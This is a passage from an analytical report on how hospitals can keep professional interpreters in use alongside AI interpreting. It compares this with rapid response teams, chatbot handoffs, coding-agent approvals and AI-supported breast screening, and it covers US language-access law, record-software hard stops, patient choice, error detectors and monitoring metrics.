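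Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers were paid and had no code of their own to protect, and they may have become bored faster than developers working on their own projects. But even if real users had caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still have missed more than half.

So approving every step gave developers little protection, and they may have lost little by giving it up. It is less clear that interruptions have replaced that protection, because the study measured how often users stepped in, not how many serious mistakes they missed.

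Clinicians may come to relax with an AI interpreter, as developers do with a coding agent, but without interrupting it more often. Experienced developers interrupt more because they can see the agent going wrong by reading or running the code. Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to test, and that trust may grow more slowly in medicine and law, where checking takes more effort. But clinicians who find a translation too hard to check may trust it anyway.

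### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the clearest example of experts doing less without any loss of quality. Normally, two radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either this standard or screening with AI. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it helped them look for cancers.

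In the trial's interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of scans went to one radiologist instead of two, because dropping the second reader halves the readings for a scan.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
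| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main test, because a cancer that appears soon after a clear result may be one the readers missed. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI passed narrowly. The higher detection rate is less likely to be due to chance than this 12% drop.

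The trial tested sending scans to a single reader together with software that helped spot cancers, so it can't show that the first change was harmless by itself. The software's help may have made up for cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. The trial also doesn't contradict the earlier mammogram experiment, in which researchers planted far more wrong suggestions than a good screening system would presumably make.

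The trial has a large limitation as a model for interpreting, because a radiologist still read every scan. The equivalent would be a professional interpreter in every conversation and a second one in risky conversations, but the AI services on sale remove the only professional. The screening software also chose the number of readers based on the finished image, whereas a rule that assigns an interpreter applies before the conversation starts.

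### Who decides, who waits and who finds out

The four services differ in who calls the expert, who bears the delay, and how mistakes come to light.

| Service | Who decides | Who bears the delay | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team | Ward staff, using written criteria | The patient, if staff call late | Abnormal readings, then a collapse or a move to intensive care |
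| Klarna's chatbot | Mostly the customer | The customer | The customer's problem remains unsolved |
| Claude Code | The user or an automated check | The user | The user reads or tests the code |
| Swedish breast screening | Software | Nobody during the appointment | Cancers appear before the next screening |
| AI interpreting | Mostly the clinician | The clinician and the patient | Often they don't |

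Klarna's customers and Claude Code's users bear the consequences of their own decisions. A customer who gives up on reaching a person goes without the refund, and a developer who approves a bad command may lose files. But a nurse who doesn't call the emergency team or an interpreter mostly puts the patient at risk.

In breast screening, a radiologist can do a second reading of the scan after the woman has gone home, so nobody has to stop an examination to get one. This removes the temptation to skip the expert to save time. Live interpreting can't avoid the delay this way, because an interpreter who listens to the recording the next day is too late to ask about a patient's chest pain.

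Interpreting differs most from the other services in how mistakes come to light. When ward staff don't call the emergency team, the abnormal pulse is still on the chart, so Considine and colleagues could count the missed calls afterwards. The Swedish researchers could count cancers that appeared after a clear scan. A mistranslated symptom, however, usually appears in the medical record only as a plausible English sentence.

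Rapid response is probably the closest match to AI interpreting, because busy hospital staff decide whether to call an expert for somebody else. But its 30% figure can't be used to forecast how often staff will hand off from AI to a human interpreter. That figure measures calls for patients who met written criteria, whereas a handoff rate covers every encounter the AI handles, including many that don't need a person. Ward staff also had no machine that could treat the patient instead. However, pressing a button for a human interpreter is less daunting than calling an intensive care team.

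The other comparisons have limits too. Klarna's customers risked money and annoyance, and most information about its chatbot comes from the company. The heaviest users of Claude Code chose to keep using it, while a nurse uses whichever interpreter the hospital buys. The Swedish women were in a trial with careful follow-up, which an ordinary hospital might not match when it introduces AI.

These four cases also can't show which of the three differences matters most, because the services differ in many other ways. Comparing decisions by the same people helps a little. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Users make both decisions themselves and don't have to wait for anyone else, so neither who decides nor the wait explains the gap. Plans come up less often than commands and give the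 user something substantial to judge. A nurse using an AI interpreter is more like a developer approving commands, because the nurse decides after each sentence whether to carry on, and carrying on has nearly always seemed fine.

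## Which rules and designs keep the expert in use?

US law required hospitals to help patients with limited English proficiency throughout the decades when hospital staff skipped professional interpreters. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services has long applied this ban to language, including in its *Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* (2003), published five years before *Getting By*. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a separate ban for health care. Yet the use of professional interpreters in emergency departments in English-speaking countries showed no clear trend between 1997 and 2025.

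One weakness is that the duty falls on the hospital, while a nurse or doctor decides whether to call. Another, as Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) point out in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, is that patients may not know they have a right to an interpreter. A study for their organisation, the National Health Law Program, identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers. In 32 of them, providers had not used competent interpreters. The cases cost a little over $5 million, or about $1 million a year. By the earlier estimate, interpreting costs a single hospital $720,000 a year. The study probably missed many cases, but fear of lawsuits alone gives a hospital little financial reason to buy more interpreting.

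The duty also comes with little funding. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, and most private insurers do not reimburse interpreting. Eighteen states reimburse it in their fee-for-service programmes for people on low incomes.

### What the regulation requires

The Section 1557 regulation is more specific than Title VI. When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge. The help must be accurate and timely, but the regulation sets no maximum wait (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, text as of 20 July 2026).

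Staff may not rely on a child or an untrained adult to interpret, with narrow exceptions. In an emergency, either can help until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or adds to what they said. A patient can also choose an adult relative, but must ask in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. The hospital must therefore provide a qualified interpreter for the request, even if a relative interprets afterward. The relative must also agree, and staff must record the arrangement and judge it appropriate.

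These restrictions cover people and don't mention software. A separate provision requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights or care, if accuracy is essential, or if the material is complex, technical or non-literal. Most clinical conversations would meet at least one of these conditions, if the provision applies to conversations at all.

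eCFR's *Definitions* leaves that unclear. It defines machine translation as "text-based", but "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". Most AI interpreters translate a text transcript of what was said, so they seem to fit. Youdelman and de Kervor read the provision as covering speech.

Other wording suggests the drafters were thinking of documents. The provision refers to the "underlying text" and to source documents. It also requires the reviewer to be a translator, and the regulation defines translators by their skill in writing. A system that converted speech to speech with no text in between would be even harder to fit into the definition.

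HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a nonbinding advisory letter to hospitals, also deals mainly with documents. But it gives the example of an emergency medical technician who uses machine translation to communicate with a patient while someone finds a qualified interpreter. HHS thought this could be reasonable if a qualified translator checked the output as soon as practicable. Haynes cites the letter as ruling out AI in place of a human interpreter in clinical conversations, but its wording doesn't go that far.

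If the provision covers speech, taking a history through an AI interpreter is hard to reconcile with it, because nobody can review a sentence before the patient hears it. A review the next day would come too late to protect the patient. If it doesn't cover speech, the regulation has no specific rule for AI interpreting. Either way, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter.

### What counts as an offer

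It therefore matters a great deal what counts as offering a human interpreter. Patients are free to decline language help, so a patient who knows that a professional is available can choose the AI. But suppose a nurse starts the AI without asking, and the only sign of a human interpreter is a button labelled in English. The hospital could call the button an offer, but a patient who couldn't read it could reasonably disagree.

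The regulation doesn't settle this case, but it directs HHS to give substantial weight to the importance of the particular conversation and to consider how well the hospital's written procedures work. A hospital would be in a stronger position if its procedure required someone to make the offer in the patient's language and record the answer.

The procedure for relatives who interpret could serve as a model for AI. On admission, a professional interpreter would explain by phone that the ward uses AI for some conversations and that the patient can ask for a person at any time. At $1 a minute, a three-minute call would cost $3 per stay, plus the nurse's time. A patient who accepts AI at admission might still want a person when discussing surgery, so staff would need to repeat the offer before important decisions.

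A professional interpreter who takes over from AI should also be able to check what the AI has already said. The emergency exceptions for relatives and children require this kind of check. Without the conversation history, the interpreter would have to ask the patient and the nurse to go back over what was said. A transcript would save time, but its mistranslations could mislead the interpreter too. An audio recording of the last few exchanges would be safer, but it would lengthen the handoff and add private data to protect.

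### Federal and Californian changes

Federal support for language services weakened in 2025 and 2026, but the Section 1557 duty to offer an interpreter remained. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on access to federal programmes. The Justice Department withdrew its language guidance the following month, according to Harvard EELP's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). Youdelman and de Kervor say Trump's order applies only to federal agencies and does not change hospitals' duties.

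In a memo that July, the Justice Department went further, arguing that language proficiency is not interchangeable with national origin, so Title VI doesn't protect it unless someone deliberately uses language as a proxy for discrimination, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’, Backs Use of AI*. Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025) reports that the department also planned to explore AI translation for its own services to save money.

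In July 2026, HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, though it still treats statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. The change matters for interpreting because a hospital with too few interpreters rarely means to discriminate. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over such effects under Title VI, so enforcement depended on the government. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, concludes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that people with these claims now have effectively no recourse under the statute, but that the change affects only Title VI.

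That leaves Section 1557 as the main protection. A federal court struck down parts of its 2024 regulation in October 2025, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) explains that those parts concerned gender identity. The Justice Department's argument is a bigger threat. Section 1557 also relies on a ban on national-origin discrimination to protect language access, so if HHS or a court applied the same argument to Section 1557, the duty to offer an interpreter would have a much weaker legal basis.

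California's legislature passed a bill requiring health plans and insurers to offer qualified interpreters, with penalties for those that didn't, but the governor vetoed it (CalMatters, *AB 843*, 2025). The bill lapsed in January 2026. Older state rules still require interpreting for members of managed care plans.

Three new California laws on AI in health care take effect on 1 January 2027. One requires large businesses to give customers access to human service agents, with exceptions for certain hospital communications, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The agent may not speak the customer's language, however. Another law requires clinics and hospitals to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations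 or analyses, so it probably excludes software that only translates, even though a wrong translation can change a diagnosis.

### Hard stops

The law leaves hospitals to work out how to make staff use the interpreters they offer. A hard stop in the record software has produced one of the largest recorded increases in interpreter use. Jaradeh and colleagues (2024) studied a US emergency department that first gave clinicians an optional standard phrase for recording interpreter use, then added a hard stop that required them to complete an entry about interpreting before they could continue. Gutman and colleagues report the results, and the table compares them with those of two other projects that relied mainly on record software.

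| Change | How the study measured use | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Optional standard phrase (Jaradeh and colleagues) | Clinicians' notes | 35% to 43% |
| Hard stop in the same department | Clinicians' notes | 43% to 97% |
| Language icon on the patient list, three-click form for recording use | Clinicians' notes | 35.7% to 64.5% |
| Language question at triage, icon, pop-up alert, note template | Interpreting records matched to visits | 77% to 86% |

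The rise with the optional phrase could be due to chance, because Jaradeh and colleagues had only 91 patients in the first period. The jump to 97% with the hard stop could not be due to chance, but it may overstate the increase in interpreter use, because the study measured documentation and the hard stop required clinicians to document interpreting. Some clinicians may have always called interpreters and only now had to record it, and others may have ticked whichever option let them continue.

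Douglas and colleagues (2024) found signs of this problem in the paediatric emergency department that bought two more video devices. More notes mentioned a professional interpreter, but patients reported no change. Both results could be accurate. If staff called an interpreter once in visits where they used to call nobody, more notes would mention a professional, but those patients still wouldn't say they always had one.

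The last row of the table shows a smaller increase but is better evidence, because it is based on interpreting records, which show calls that took place. In the Philadelphia department, the share of visits without a professional interpreter fell from 23% to 14%. The project changed the department's record software, triage questions and emails to clinicians, and left its interpreter service as it was. However, the project ran in 2020, when the pandemic changed how staff elsewhere talked to families, so these changes may not explain the whole drop.

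The result seems to conflict with the one at the Mayo Clinic, where reminders made almost no difference. Timing may be one reason. In Philadelphia the alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record, often shortly before a conversation. The Mayo Clinic's messages went to a nurse, who then had to arrange an in-person visit.

A hospital could make it more difficult to get past a hard stop with a false entry by asking for a call number. Staff would get the number from the interpreter, and the software would check it against the interpreting company's records. For consent to surgery, the software could hold the form until staff entered a valid number. Staff would need an override for emergencies, and someone would have to check how often they used it.

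Hard stops also add time to every encounter, even when nothing is wrong. A 20-second form used in 30 encounters takes ten minutes of a nurse's shift, longer than the 8-minute call in the earlier model. Frequent alerts also lose their effect, just as Claude Code's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session. A hard stop therefore makes most sense for a few important steps, such as consent, discharge and new medicines.

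### The question at check-in

Hospital staff are unlikely to call an interpreter for a patient whose record says she speaks English, so it matters how they first ask about language. Three emergency departments in Gutman and colleagues' review introduced standard questions about language, along with other changes.

| Question at check-in or triage | Result in that department |
|---|---|
| How well the patient speaks and understands English | No change in the share of patients who always had a professional |
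| Which language the patient would like for care today, then whether staff can provide free interpreting in it | Visits with a professional up from 53% to 82% |
| Whether the patient speaks other languages, then, after a mention of free and quick interpreters, which language to use | Visits with a professional up from 77% to 86% |

The results don't show which question works best, because each department changed several things and the first department measured interpreter use differently. But the first question has a clear disadvantage, because it relies on patients to judge their own English. The other two ask which language the patient wants and mention that help is free.

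Rewording the question about a patient's language costs almost nothing, but it can change the statistics without changing care. Suppose 100 patients speak another language at home and 40 of them get a professional interpreter. If the new wording leads 20 of the other 60 to be counted as English speakers, the rate rises from 40% to 50% (40 of 80) with no extra interpreter calls. Some of those 20 may speak perfect English, while others may have misunderstood the question.

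### Feedback, pay and language tests

Some hospitals showed staff their own interpreter use, along with making other changes. A children's ward went further and added each doctor's interpreter use to an existing bonus scheme. Documented use there rose from 64% to 98%, but the ward also added video devices, taught staff and gave interpreters a daily schedule of doctors' visits to each patient. A bonus based on doctors' notes gives them a reason to record interpreter use even when there was none, so it should depend on records of interpreting sessions instead.

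Clinicians who speak some Spanish call interpreters least, and testing their language skills addresses this separate problem. The regulation already lets staff talk to patients in another language without an interpreter only if they have shown the hospital that they are proficient and the hospital has made this part of their job. By that standard, most of the 22 doctors in Chen and colleagues' survey who rated their own skills as fair or poor should not have been relying on them.

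Use of professional interpreters rose modestly at the US primary care clinic that tested clinicians' spoken Spanish, but the clinic also introduced video interpreting, and the study can't separate the two effects. A poor test result could make a doctor more willing to call an interpreter, while a good one could lead them to call less often, as emergency doctors seem to have done after their Spanish course. Calling less often isn't a problem if the pass mark is high enough for the conversations these doctors have with patients. Testing takes staff time, and clinicians who fail will need interpreters, which adds to the hospital's costs.

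AI interpreting makes testing clinicians' language skills less useful, because any clinician can now get by in Burmese without knowing the language. A hospital would instead have to test the software in each language and decide which languages and tasks it was good enough for.

### Assigning encounters to people in advance

Booking the interpreter before the clinician has to decide may be the most reliable way to overcome a clinician's reluctance to call one. The US hospital that raised the use of professional interpreters among its diabetes patients from 19% to 83% did this for outpatients. Staff phoned patients to confirm their language and book an interpreter, and the hospital linked its appointments to the interpreter system. Inside the hospital, an interpreter made daily rounds to tell staff and families about the service.

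The study measured interpreter use from interpreting records rather than notes, but it had no comparison group. The hospital also changed a field in its records from "primary language" to "language for care", which may have removed some patients who preferred English from the count of those needing an interpreter. Most of the increase was probably still real, because this change could explain all of it only if that count had fallen by more than three-quarters.

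Booking interpreters in advance works for appointments and planned ward rounds, but not for an emergency at 3 a.m. It also costs money when patients don't turn up, because on-site interpreters often charge for a minimum period.

For AI interpreting, Haynes proposes sorting encounters into three groups. Human interpreters would handle informed consent, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, new cancer diagnoses and serious emergencies such as strokes. AI could help with discharge instructions, preparation for procedures and routine follow-up visits, with human review or ready access to an interpreter. AI alone could handle appointment reminders, directions and messages about non-urgent problems.

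The middle group is the weak point. One of Haynes's examples of a routine follow-up is a doctor asking how the patient is feeling and whether there are any new issues. A doctor would first hear about chest pain by asking those same questions. Somebody also has to read a patient's message before deciding that it isn't urgent. For a stroke, waiting for a human interpreter could do more harm than starting with AI. A sensible rule for emergencies would require starting the AI and calling a professional interpreter at the same time, so the clinician doesn't have to choose between them.

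The hospital could build the rest of the rule into the tablet. For consent conversations, the tablet would call a professional interpreter by default, and clinicians would have to give a reason to use AI instead. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which clinicians take an extra step to reach a person. The default would work poorly for languages with long waits unless the hospital booked interpreters ahead, and staff might label a conversation as routine to avoid the delay.

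### Giving patients the choice

Patients may have good reasons to want a human interpreter before anything goes wrong. Heldenberg quotes a Spanish-speaking patient from a study in NEJM Catalyst, a medical journal: "AI may not understand some words we use in my country." He says a patient's preference is enough reason to switch to a human, even for a simple conversation.

A button alone is unlikely to be enough, since patients often didn't know about the bedside phones either. One children's ward gave families cards for requesting an interpreter, had a Spanish interpreter on the ward at busy times, taught staff and used a dashboard. Together, these measures raised the documented use of professional interpreters on ward rounds and in other weekday care from 39.4% to 51.9%. A card also works for a patient who is too shy to interrupt a doctor.

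The recorded message at the start of an AI interpreting session should mention that a human interpreter is free and give the likely wait. A patient with a headache may be happy to wait one minute for a Spanish interpreter, while another may prefer to start with AI if a Haitian Creole interpreter will take fifteen. The phrase that triggers a handoff to a human interpreter has to work in the patient's language, and a large physical button would help patients whose speech the software fails to recognise.

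Asking every patient whether they want a human interpreter will increase the number of calls. If a clinic uses AI in 50 encounters a week and 20 of those patients choose a person, ten-minute calls at $1 a minute would cost an extra $200 a week. Some of those calls won't improve the translation, but they may still matter to a patient who would otherwise leave out something important because she didn't trust the machine.

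### Letting software call the interpreter

An automatic trigger doesn't depend on anyone in the room noticing a problem. Suppose AI interprets 1,000 encounters and makes a serious error in 50 of them. A detector catches 80% of those 50 and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950. It sends 40 of the encounters with serious errors to a person, misses 10, and causes 95 needless handoffs.

The 135 handoffs take 8 minutes each, for a total of 18 hours of clinicians' time, or 27 minutes for each error caught. In the earlier model, a clinician valued avoiding a serious misunderstanding at 200 minutes of their time, so the detector would be well worth using. But only 30% of its handoffs would be justified, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

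| Situation | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless handoffs | Share of handoffs justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors, automatic handoff | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 errors, but staff accept only a third of prompts | 13 | 37 | 32 | 30% |
| 10 errors, automatic handoff | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 errors, stricter detector with 50% caught and 2% false alarms | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |

The second row shows what a hospital loses if the software only suggests a handoff. The one-third figure roughly matches how often ward staff in the Australian studies called the emergency team when a patient met the calling criteria. A nurse would find a warning about a fluent translation harder to check than an abnormal pulse.

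The third row shows that as translation improves and errors become rarer, a larger share of alarms is false. Each error caught takes 107 minutes of clinicians' time, and about 13 in 14 handoffs are unnecessary. Staff would probably look for a way to turn the detector off. A less sensitive detector causes fewer interruptions but misses more errors, so a hospital might use a high-sensitivity setting for medicines and consent and a lower one for meal choices.

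No published trial appears to have tested such a detector in live medical interpreting, and catching 80% may be optimistic. In Mehandru and colleagues' study, the software that estimated translation quality for doctors was right only 66% of the time. A second translation system that works from the original audio might catch some of the fluent errors that other detectors miss, but it could make the same mistakes as the first if trained on similar data.

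Patients with unusual accents or quiet voices would set off the detector more often, so they would have more needless handoffs and wait more often. Some would be better off with a human interpreter anyway, but a hospital should check that the detector isn't simply making their visits longer.

### What hospitals should measure

A hospital needs to know how often professional interpreters take part in encounters with patients who need interpreting. It should count every such encounter and report separately how many involved a professional, AI alone, an ad hoc interpreter, a clinician who had passed a language test, or nobody. Patients who declined a professional should stay in the count, because otherwise a ward could improve its rate by recording more refusals. The hospital should also record who offered the professional and in which language.

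A hospital should also break the figures down by task, so that a visit with one interpreted exchange doesn't count as fully interpreted. Tracking every conversation this way would take too much time, so the hospital could observe a small sample each month and ask patients afterwards whether they always had the interpreter they wanted.

Hospitals should measure time to connect from when someone asks for a human interpreter until the interpreter starts working, and they should include callers who give up. An average across all calls can hide the languages with the worst service. If 95 Spanish calls connect in 30 seconds and 5 Haitian Creole calls take 15 minutes, the average is about 1.2 minutes. A hospital would learn more from the share of calls in each language that connect within two minutes, with separate figures for day and night.

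Missed handoffs are the hardest to count, because finding them takes a bilingual reviewer. Heldenberg points out that a hospital can have a working handoff button and still know nothing about how well its AI performs. Reviewers could sort errors into matters of style, problems of clarity and critical errors of meaning, as translators do with drafts from the AI company Jaide.

Small reviews can be falsely reassuring. In the detector example, 865 encounters stay with the AI and 10 of them contain a serious error. A random sample of 100 would have a 29% chance of including none of those 10, while a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. Reviewing 300 recordings at ten minutes each would take 50 hours and cost about $1,500 in wages at the median pay of hospital interpreters, before benefits and other costs.

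The hospital could reduce that cost by focusing its reviews on conversations where errors are likely or dangerous, such as those in Burmese or about new medicines, as long as it also reviewed a random sample. It would need patients' permission to keep recordings and strict limits on who could hear them. Haynes recommends training interpreters to supervise AI and check its quality. That work would give the hospital another reason to keep interpreters on staff, provided it didn't take hours away from patients waiting for an interpreter.
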